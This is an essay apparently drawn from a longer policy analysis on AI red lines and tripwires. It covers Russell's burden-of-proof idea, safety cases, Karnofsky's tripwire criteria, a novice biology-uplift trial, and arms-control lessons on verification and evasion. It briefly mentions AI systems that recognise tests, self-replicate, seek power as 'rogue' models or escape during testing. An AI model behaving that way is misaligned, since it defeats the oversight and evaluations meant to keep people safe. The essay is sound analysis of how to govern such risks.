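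The analogy is persuasive about who should carry the burden. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that manufacturers in other high-risk industries already carry it. The analogy is less persuasive about how much Russell's rule would make us lose. In his story, aeroplanes are available, so grounding the birds would lose little, but he concedes in the same talk that his preferred kinds of AI are not ready to replace ChatGPT. Anyone who thinks today's models do a lot of good and modest harm will consider the loss large, while anyone who thinks similar systems could soon cause human extinction will consider it small.

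### Whether a developer's proof can replace outside checking

Unlike the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the council does not include verifiability among its properties, and its article mentions verifiability only as something that red lines might improve. Russell places the burden of proof on the developer, which explains the omission. An inspector who had to show that a system will cross a line would need facts that the developer holds. When the developer must instead show that the system will not cross it, the inspector can refuse permission whenever the evidence is missing.

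This works best with formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets a written specification. Russell wants to use proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which each program comes with a proof that the hardware checks before running the program. Users would not have to trust the developer or any certifying authority. But someone would still have to check that the specification matches the red line. That may be feasible for a rule against copying files, but "does not advise malicious actors" would be much harder to specify.

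Formal proof is probably out of reach for current language models. The alternative is a safety case, which somebody has to judge. The council takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. A ministry team and BAE Systems drew up a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft that missed the key dangers. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave (2017) later described the result as "paper safety" and blamed, among other things, audits that looked only at process and a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe.

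The Nimrod team also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, so involving an outsider was not enough. A useful checker must look for reasons the argument is wrong and have the power to withhold approval.

Safety cases for AI may be weaker still. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare them with those in aerospace, where engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. Much of the work on AI safety cases instead argues that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. That is weak evidence if the model can recognise a test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is more optimistic and argues that setting out the reasoning explicitly helps developers and third parties spot its flaws. Third parties can do so only if they see both the argument and the evidence.

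Putting the burden on developers therefore makes outside checking easier but doesn't replace it. Outsiders no longer have to catch a system crossing a red line, but they still have to judge the developer's argument and confirm that the released system is the one it describes. To help confirm this, participants in The Future Society's meeting proposed cryptographic commitments, which are tamper-proof records of what a developer said about a system before release. These would expose later changes, but not a developer who never asked for permission. Russell's hardware would not run unproved software from anyone, which would help once most computers had it.

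### Why obvious unacceptability leads to late lines

Requiring that the prohibited act be obviously unacceptable has two advantages. Russell expects AI companies to spend billions of dollars on lobbying and public relations, so he wants lines that politicians can easily defend. The requirement also keeps false alarms low, because few people have a legitimate need to do something that almost everyone condemns.

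However, people usually find an act obviously unacceptable because they can see the harm in it. Physical attacks and defamation are already harmful when they happen, so a line against them gives no lead time. A line against weapons advice gives some, since the recipient still has to build the weapon. A line against self-replication may give more, since one extra copy of a program hurts nobody and the danger is that people may later be unable to shut all the copies down. But the severe harm is also less obvious, because recognizing it means accepting a prediction about what the copies will do.

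Capabilities that appear even earlier would fail the council's criterion altogether. A model that can answer difficult virology questions or speed up AI research looks useful. Either capability might be a sensible tripwire, but neither is a severe harm or breaks a norm. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell gave a different reason for not drawing such lines: nobody could yet identify the class of systems whose further development might lead to an existential risk. Better science could fix that problem, but the council's criterion would exclude these lines even if scientists knew exactly where to put them.

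What counts as obvious can change. Most people now consider drunk driving unacceptable even when the driver gets home safely, because they know it often leads to crashes. But they learned this from many crashes, and nobody wants to learn the danger of engineered pandemics by living through them.

Russell's burden of proof makes up some of the time lost when a line is drawn late. Even if the forbidden act is itself the harm, the developer must prove before release that the system won't commit it. A late line would do little damage if these proofs were reliable, but with a safety case as poor as the Nimrod's, the harm itself could be the first sign of a mistake. A system could also escape during testing, before any proof was due.

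In February 2026 Russell told a conference in Paris that AI systems' growing capabilities and their behaviour in tests were "flashing warning signals" that should prompt policymakers to act, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). A worrying test result usually harms nobody, so it would not violate a line that met the council's criteria. A government that adopted only such lines would have no duty to respond to such a result.

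## Karnofsky's criteria for tripwire capabilities

A tripwire would create such a duty, because the developer has to respond to what a model can do, even if the model has harmed nobody. But AI models have many capabilities, and most don't justify costly protections. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for choosing the ones that do:

- There is a plausible threat, meaning that a model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces if its developer released it widely without special protections.
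- Protections strong enough to make the risk low could be hard to put in place.
- Without those protections, the damage could be very high.
- The description of the capability is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval, which is the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

When Karnofsky wrote, most proposed tripwires came from AI companies, which had published little about how they chose them. He based his own on conversations with those companies, the American and British AI safety institutes and outside specialists, and he calls the result a sketch. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic a month after the paper came out. Readers may therefore want to check whether the criteria are too easy on AI companies,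 although he argues that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

### The reasons for the criteria

Karnofsky requires that protections be difficult because a developer can apply an easy fix as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without needing an elaborate promise. If-then commitments are for protections that take long preparation or that nobody has invented yet. His examples are making a model refuse dangerous requests reliably, securing its weights against thieves, and detecting or preventing "rogue" behaviour, in which a model seeks power that nobody meant it to have.

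For damage, Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion. In principle, protections should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. Protections that removed a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, for example, would be worth up to $1 billion. "Nontrivial" and "substantial" are as vague as "unduly" in the Beijing statement, but the vagueness does less harm here because people use the words only to choose tripwires, not to decide whether a model has crossed one.

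The damage also has to stay high after people react to it. A model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their fraud detection after the first incidents, perhaps with the same kind of AI.

Karnofsky wants descriptions that can guide a test because company policies used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which two testers could interpret very differently. The ambiguity mattered little while models failed even easy tests, because they were far below the threshold on any interpretation. With stronger models, the result may depend on which interpretation the tester chooses.

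The last criterion keeps the list short and limits speculation. Karnofsky mostly considers skills that some humans already have. He imagines an AI system as a remote worker who can write code, make plans and hold conversations but can't turn up in person, and asks what could go wrong if many people had access to copies of such a worker. The last criterion is in some tension with the one about difficult protections, because developers need to start earlier on protections that take longer to build.

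Karnofsky arrives at six tripwires. He considers the case for high damage weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others.

| An AI model that can | Possible limit eval | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 |
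| Raise several modest state weapons programmes to the level of a team of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need the best experts | Possibly worse than a natural pandemic |
| Raise a modest state cyber programme to the level of the top intelligence services | Cyber specialists attack the systems of organisations that have agreed to it | Hard to estimate |
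| Find or exploit valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Specialists try to find flaws faster with the model's help | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Make professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for the same effect | Professionals try to beat the usual cost of changing a vote | Hard to estimate, includes loss of trust in elections |
| Do the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | The model attempts tasks taken from researchers' own work | Speculative, up to human extinction |

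### How a limit eval works

A tester starts by describing the hardest test that would be safe and feasible within about a year. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. The tester then looks for tasks that are easier to test and that any model able to pass the hard test could also do, such as answering questions about biology. If the model fails one of these, the tester can stop testing, and if it passes, the tester needs a harder test.

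A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, since success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world, but no harder practical test remains to settle the question. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the danger is real and put the protections in place. Russell also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, but from the start rather than only after a model passes the limit eval.

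*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, even when the model fails it, because people outside the laboratory may find methods the testers didn't try. Developers therefore need protections against more than the model has demonstrated, but can't be sure how much more. This uncertainty is a smaller problem when a model fails a very easy task than when it narrowly fails a hard one.

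A model's risk is hard to judge when it has passed the quick tests but nobody has yet run the more demanding one. Anthropic (2026) describes being in this position with biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either.

### The weapons tripwire, criterion by criterion

Karnofsky's first tripwire is much the same as the weapons example in his earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The model advises a novice who has a college education but no relevant training. In the primer, Karnofsky suggested possible figures of $50,000, six months and a better than 10% chance of success.

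The threat is plausible because few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. A model that could replace an expert would make that expertise available to anyone who wanted it. This assumes that remote advice can make up for a lack of hands-on training, which researchers were still testing when Karnofsky wrote. The threat also depends on things other than AI. If suppliers of synthetic DNA and other key materials checked their customers carefully enough, even good advice might not be enough to make a weapon.

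Karnofsky thought that preventing jailbreaks and securing the weights might each require breakthroughs. Anthropic has since found that protecting against attackers with modest resources is feasible at a reasonable cost. Those protections took a lot of work, so the tripwire still meets this criterion, though perhaps less clearly than he expected.

The tripwire easily meets the damage criterion. Karnofsky cites an estimate of $13.8 trillion in output lost to COVID-19 by 2024, so an attack that did 1% as much economic damage would still exceed his $100 billion threshold. The tripwire's description can also guide a limit eval, because it specifies who receives the advice, what resources they have and what counts as success. Researchers can recruit people who fit the description and give them a harmless task.

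The claim that the capability might arrive soon was a guess in December 2024. Within months, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti writes for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Righetti and others then tested whether this kind of knowledge would help a novice in a real laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

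The nearest thing to a limit eval for this tripwire is the randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

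Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

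The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more members of the AI group completed the step. In an analysis they devised afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical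 task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

Even so, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the end, those with AI thought it was less useful than they had at first, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

On Karnofsky's figures, these models had not crossed the tripwire. The success rate was below 10%, and the AI group did no better overall than the internet group. But the trial was too small to be conclusive. If the true success rate were 10%, a group of 77 would still have a result this low about one time in ten. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

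The study was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants received a laboratory and materials, and didn't have to join the steps into one project. But they had only 156 hours, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

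An easier test had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices do biology tasks on a computer. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet, and even better than experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, reports that the AI users in the computer study were 4.16 times more accurate than the internet users. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, compares the gap between the two studies to the difference between memorising a driver's manual and driving.

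Experts had expected the laboratory result to be closer to the computer one. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about five times the actual figure, and the virologists' was 40%.

If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the difference would add $4 billion to that year's expected damage. These are rough guesses, but they let someone compare a laboratory result with the cost of protections, as Karnofsky's damage criterion requires.

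### Why the answer came late

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. According to Righetti, companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, and a team of four spent more than a year setting it up and running it. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology test questions, so he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic, which supported a laboratory trial of this kind, complains that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

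The delay matters more if newer models give better advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on transcripts of the participants' exchanges with the models. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so the trial is weak evidence about current models, and someone would have to repeat it to find out how much has changed. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but they had been badly wrong about the first trial.

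Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests, which companies would still run on every model. This works only if a developer can tighten its protections after release, which it can't do if it has published the weights, because it can't take them back. He also wants developers to build protections before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters against weapons advice probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

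In practice, a developer can't wait for the slower limit eval before acting. It has to respond to the quick tests, accept some false alarms, and use the limit eval to learn whether the response was justified. Anthropic did roughly this when it added protections while still unsure whether its models had crossed its own threshold.

### What the list leaves out

Karnofsky's five criteria don't cover who checks the tests or what happens to a developer who ignores them, and he acknowledges that he sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability. In his primer, he expects if-then commitments to need outside auditors and regulation eventually, because voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Until then, the company that would have to delay its product also designs the test, runs it and interprets the result. It could avoid a tripwire by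 making little effort to find out what its model can do.

The laboratory trial shows that outsiders can run a demanding test, and the researchers registered their main measure before it began. But they tested models without the usual filters, and outsiders normally need the developer's help to get such models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

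The list also doesn't require universality, in either sense. A company can adopt a tripwire without anyone else's agreement, which is a large practical advantage, but its competitors can carry on as before. The primer suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a developer without such commitments were close to building a more capable model.

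Karnofsky's criteria also omit the World Economic Forum council's requirement of obvious unacceptability, but people who accept a tripwire only have to agree that the protections are worth the burden they impose. The criteria about damage and difficult protections address that question directly. Karnofsky even suggests that if a model crosses the tripwire for persuasion, the best response might be to let everyone use it to persuade, so that people willing to break the rules don't gain an advantage. That response would make no sense if the tripwire were a ban.

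The difference shrinks when a developer can't build the protections. Karnofsky says in the primer that such a developer should not release the model or even store it. For that developer, the tripwire is a ban, and people who accepted the tripwire as a safety measure may object that they never agreed the capability was unacceptable.

### One capability as an early sign of others

Karnofsky kept some capabilities off his list because another tripwire would probably give warning of them. AI that can do research and development on its own might be dangerous in robotics, surveillance and several other fields, but he proposes a tripwire only for research on AI itself. He expects AI to master this earlier than most other research, because AI companies are especially keen to automate their own work, experiments give quick results, and little of the work requires a physical presence. AI's ability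 in this field may also be easier to test.

This shortcut is reasonable if capabilities arrive in the order Karnofsky expects, but some narrow skills may not. A model could become very good at finding software flaws, a skill he gives its own tripwire, before it could replace an AI researcher. For dangers that involve physical work, the warning could come much too early. The novices in the trial got little measurable help with laboratory work from models that could outperform virologists on written questions, and skill at AI research might be an equally poor guide to skill in a robotics workshop.

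The warning could also leave little time to act, because AI that can do AI research is a danger in its own right. When Karnofsky wrote, the leading companies probably had no more than a few hundred top researchers each. A model that could replace them might supply the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. Other dangerous capabilities could then follow faster than anyone could build protections against them. He therefore suggests preparing, before a model crosses this tripwire, for a wide range of risks, including some that still seem speculative.

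## What arms-control scholars say makes a prohibition hold

Karnofsky's criteria help a single company or government choose its own tripwires. Arms-control scholars study limits between rival governments, which distrust each other and which no court can force to comply. Such a limit usually lasts only while each government prefers it to having no limit and expects the others to keep it. Much of the scholarship is about how rivals come to expect the same limit and how they would detect a violation.

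### "No gas" and "some gas"

Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had poison gas in the Second World War but almost never used it against each other in battle. All three had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, but the German and Soviet governments broke many other promises. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that each side held back for fear of retaliation, and that the Protocol only gave them a rule that both could keep if they chose to. The blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (Isegoria, 2026) reprints much of his argument.

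Schelling asks why the two sides used no gas at all, when they could have allowed it against soldiers but not civilians, or only for the side defending itself. He grants that some of these rules might have made sense. But enemies at war can't easily discuss details, so each has to guess which rule the other would accept, and a wrong guess may end the restraint altogether. Because "some gas" could mean dozens of different rules, "no gas" is almost the only rule that each side can expect the other to think of.

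If an army may use ten nuclear weapons, it is hard to say why it may not use eleven. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than an equivalent load of ordinary explosive, but everyone treats it as a different kind of weapon, and Schelling thinks this shared belief is enough to create a boundary. During the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. A line some distance to either side might have worked just as well, but everyone already knew where the river was.

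A conspicuous limit can also grow stronger the longer it is observed. Schelling thought that if the United States had used nuclear weapons in Korea, governments would have expected to see them in later wars. Because it didn't, each further year without their use gave governments another reason to expect restraint.

This argument applies best when rivals can't talk. Schelling says that with enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere, so an AI treaty could contain an arbitrary threshold, as one of the Global Call's organisers argued. A conspicuous limit is more useful when talks break down or someone tries to reinterpret the text. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is close to "no gas", while the Beijing statement's rule against "substantially" helping weapon designers is closer to "some gas". A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations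 on training a model is clear, but it resembles a rule that allows ten bombs. Two governments would never arrive at it independently, and a developer who reached it would see no special reason to stop.

Conspicuous limits are often crude, and even they have borderline cases. The United States, for example, used tear gas in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it.

### Whether governments want a ban and can make it work

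In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, review past attempts to restrict weapons. They divide the factors behind success into desirability and feasibility. Governments find a ban more desirable if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A ban is more feasible if governments can draw a clear line, they can verify each other's compliance, and only a few countries need to cooperate.

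The ban on gas, one of the restrictions in their review, mostly held in the Second World War. Gas had some military value, but soldiers on both sides had masks, and the wind could blow it back at the army that released it. People who remembered the First World War found it horrible. An army could hardly hide a gas attack from its victims, who could retaliate with gas of their own. Restraint was weaker where the victims could not retaliate this way, as when Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China.

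The other restriction, a protocol of 1936, required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it. The rule was fairly clear, the major naval powers had accepted it, and drowning civilian sailors was horrible too. But submarines had no room for survivors, and one that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, so obeying the rule meant giving up most of what made the weapon useful. A German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* on the day Britain declared war, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

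The comparison suggests that clarity and wide agreement aren't enough to make a ban hold when governments badly want what it prohibits. That is discouraging for many red lines on AI capabilities, because the skills that make a model dangerous often make it valuable too. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible and look for narrower limits. Verification is especially hard because an army could change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest four approaches to this problem: intrusive inspections, limits on a weapon's physical features, rules about behaviour that outsiders can observe, and controls on computing hardware.

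### How states get around red lines

Dan Altman, a political scientist, studies red lines from the point of view of the state that wants to get past them. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares such a state to a thief facing a rich man who is holding a wallet. The thief could shoot the man, threaten to shoot unless he hands over the wallet, or grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back. This last method is a fait accompli, a limited gain that someone takes without permission, hoping the other side will put up with it.

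Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that a red line is especially vulnerable to a fait accompli if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

| Weakness | Example from history | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: nothing sets the limit apart from others close to it | Italy and Japan built cruisers somewhat heavier than the treaty limit of 10,000 tons | A developer goes slightly over a limit on computing power |
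| Imprecise: the wording has several reasonable readings | Israel promised not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and its ambassador suggested in 1968 that an untested, unannounced weapon would not count | A developer argues that its model's help with weapons is not "substantial" |
| Incomplete: the line leaves another route open | Governments renounced shells whose sole purpose was to spread gas, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders | A developer keeps within a limit on training and improves the model afterwards |
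| Unverifiable: outsiders can't establish what happened | Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in 2014 | A company uses a dangerous model internally and never announces it |

The 1899 declaration that covered the shells in the third row was in effect a "some gas" rule, and it failed within a year of the start of the First World War.

Altman tested the theory on land grabs, in which one state seizes a small part of another's territory. Two-thirds of those since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. These grabs were also less likely to start a war. States presumably choose targets where they expect a weak response, so the grey area may not cause all of the difference. But a state looking for an easy gain would still have good reason to start with a grey area.

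By 2018, states had seized islands from each other 36 times in a century, and only the seizure of the Falklands had led to war. No third country had fired a shot to defend the victim. AI agreements could face the same problem, because most governments would be third parties when a developer elsewhere crossed a red line. They would have milder options than war, such as closing their markets, but would still have to accept losses over something that might not have harmed them yet.

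*Salami Tactics* (2021) defines salami tactics as a series of limited faits accomplis, each too small to provoke the response that the whole would. These tactics have been rare in territorial disputes since 1918, perhaps because soldiers on a new piece of land are easy to notice. They may suit AI better. A company that gave AI systems a slightly larger share of its research every month might never take a step that looked like crossing a line.

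South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* objects that Altman's theory works only if the defender is reluctant to use force first. In 1999 Pakistani troops slipped across the line dividing Kashmir and occupied positions near Kargil without firing. India attacked as soon as it found them, and Pakistan lost what it had gained. A line with gaps can therefore hold if its defender is known to respond quickly and can undo the gain. In AI, the gain can't be undone once a developer has published a model's weights.

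### Saying what will happen

Altman warns that a clear declaration will not stop a fait accompli unless the other side also expects a response. Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst who wrote *The Diplomacy of Red Lines* (2016), advises governments against being vague at the same time about where a limit lies and what will happen to those who cross it.

In September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union that if it put offensive missiles in Cuba, "the gravest issues would arise". The demand was fairly clear, and the vague threat left him free to choose a naval blockade instead of an invasion. But Soviet leaders had decided months earlier to send the missiles, so even a perfectly worded warning might have come too late. AI regulators face a similar problem if they announce a limit after developers have paid for the computers and begun training.

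One drawback of a clear limit is that others may take it as permission for everything short of it. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians dispute how much the speech contributed to the invasion. An AI company could similarly deliberately train a model to fall just below a published threshold.

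Officials within one government may also disagree about whether a rival has crossed a line. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) notes that American policymakers in the Cold War had no agreed standard for judging Soviet deployments. The bombers and submarines that would survive a Soviet attack reassured doves, who therefore had less reason to see a new deployment as intolerable. Officials judging an AI model could be similarly divided if some trusted its safeguards and others looked only at its capabilities.

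### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), ask why governments so seldom limit their weapons when an arms race costs everyone money. They answer that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but a government won't let them see so much that a rival could use the information against it. If, for example, inspectors would need to visit 20 sites to be confident of finding a secret programme, a government that can safely open only ten can't make a deal, even if it fully intends to comply.

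One case arms-control scholars use is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors searching for banned weapons wanted access to the buildings and documents of Saddam Hussein's security services, which also protected him from coups and foreign attack. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on those services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' facilities. Iraq had by then destroyed most of its banned weapons, but other governments took its obstruction of the inspectors as a sign of guilt, and the supposed weapons became the main public justification for the 2003 invasion.

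In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to technologies with both civil and military uses. They conclude that agreements are hardest to reach when inspectors can't easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is built deeply into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to examine more closely when the uses look alike, as they do with centrifuges that can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. A close examination also reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

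Governments could count each other's battleships in the 1920s without learning much else, because a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship. AI is nearly the opposite. From outside, a data centre training a medical model looks much like one training a model for cyberattacks, and the same building may serve hospitals, banks and an army. An inspector who could copy a model's weights to test them could also steal the model.

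### Verifying an AI agreement

Inspectors would not face this dilemma if they could check whether a rule had been kept without learning anything else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to do this for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that what a developer declares is true and within the rules, and that it has not left out extra work in a known data centre or an entire unreported data centre.

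One of their methods uses physical sensors. Suppose a country declares that a data centre trained a certain model, using certain data and code, and that the model can't give dangerous weapons advice. Both sides would inspect and guard a small, separate group of computers, which would repeat parts of the training to check whether the results matched the declaration. Power meters in the data centre would show roughly how much computing it had done, and a large gap between that amount and the declared work would suggest a hidden project. The guarded computers could then test whether the model gives dangerous weapons advice and report the score without giving the foreign inspectors the model.

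A second method would place devices on the cables between chips to intercept the data they exchange and compare it with the declared work. A third would use security features inside the chips to record what the chips had done. This method could have the smallest margin of error, but a government would have to trust chips that a rival's supplier might have tampered with. The other three methods depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by intelligence agencies.

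Baker and colleagues call these six layers of verification and argue that each could verify compliance on its own if fully built. Using several together should work much better. If three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But the failures may be related. A small team whose members stayed loyal could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and if it worked at a hidden site, sensors in declared data centres would not detect it either.

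The larger problem is that much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. A treaty that came into force soon would therefore depend mainly on people's willingness to talk, which gives an advantage to the rivals of more open societies.

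Even perfect equipment would verify only a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a test. Someone would still have to show that models below that score were safe. The scheme also leaves out smaller projects, which matters more as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power. Whoever controls the monitoring devices may also gain access to secrets or the power to shut down a competitor. The working paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

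### A broad ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972, does well on nearly every measure except verification. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Almost every state has joined. Few people defend germ warfare, and the United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little need for biological ones.

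The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Convention defines what is banned by its purpose, so it covers agents that nobody had invented in 1972. But a fermenter that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so an outsider who sees one learns little about what its owner intends. Vaynman and Volpe describe this combination of problems.

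The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and scientists disagreed about the evidence for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. A team led by Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

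One of the largest violations in the history of arms control came to light only through an accident and a defector. That supports including whistleblowers among the six layers, but the defector, Pasechnik, came forward some 14 years after the treaty took effect. The lack of inspections also left the United States with no convincing way to show that it wasn't running a programme of its own. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed it was.

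Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' secrets at risk. Its objection that the inspections were both too weak and too intrusive illustrates Coe and Vaynman's dilemma.

The ban on biological weapons still seems to have had some effect. No government openly claims a right to them, and the Soviet Union had to hide its programme, which must have made it harder to use as a threat. But an AI agreement with the same design would give little protection against a developer or state that thought the gains were worth lying for. Wide membership might even make things worse if it persuaded other governments that they no longer needed to watch for violations.

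### A ban before the weapon was in use

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The Red Cross and Sweden had campaigned for the ban for years. The harm was easy to predict because doctors already knew from accidents what a laser does to a retina. Blinding soldiers for life was also horrifying, even by the standards of war.

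The line came after the technology existed but before the harm it was meant to prevent. A Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale that year, and the American army was preparing to buy its own laser weapon, which the Pentagon cancelled at about the time of the agreement. Negotiators could discuss actual devices instead of guessing what engineers might build. No army yet depended on the weapon, so none had to give up much. The equivalent moment for an AI line might come when a laboratory has shown that a dangerous capability is possible but nobody has built a business or a military plan around it. That moment could be short, since a developer can copy a finished model far faster than a factory can make lasers.

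The laser ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's only combat function or one of several. This wording avoids one of the mistakes of the 1899 declaration, under which a gas shell that also scattered shrapnel was arguably legal. The ban still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and it doesn't cover blindness that is a side effect of lasers used to measure distance or guide weapons. The agreement provides for no inspectors, and even an inspector might struggle to tell a powerful dazzler from a blinding weapon.

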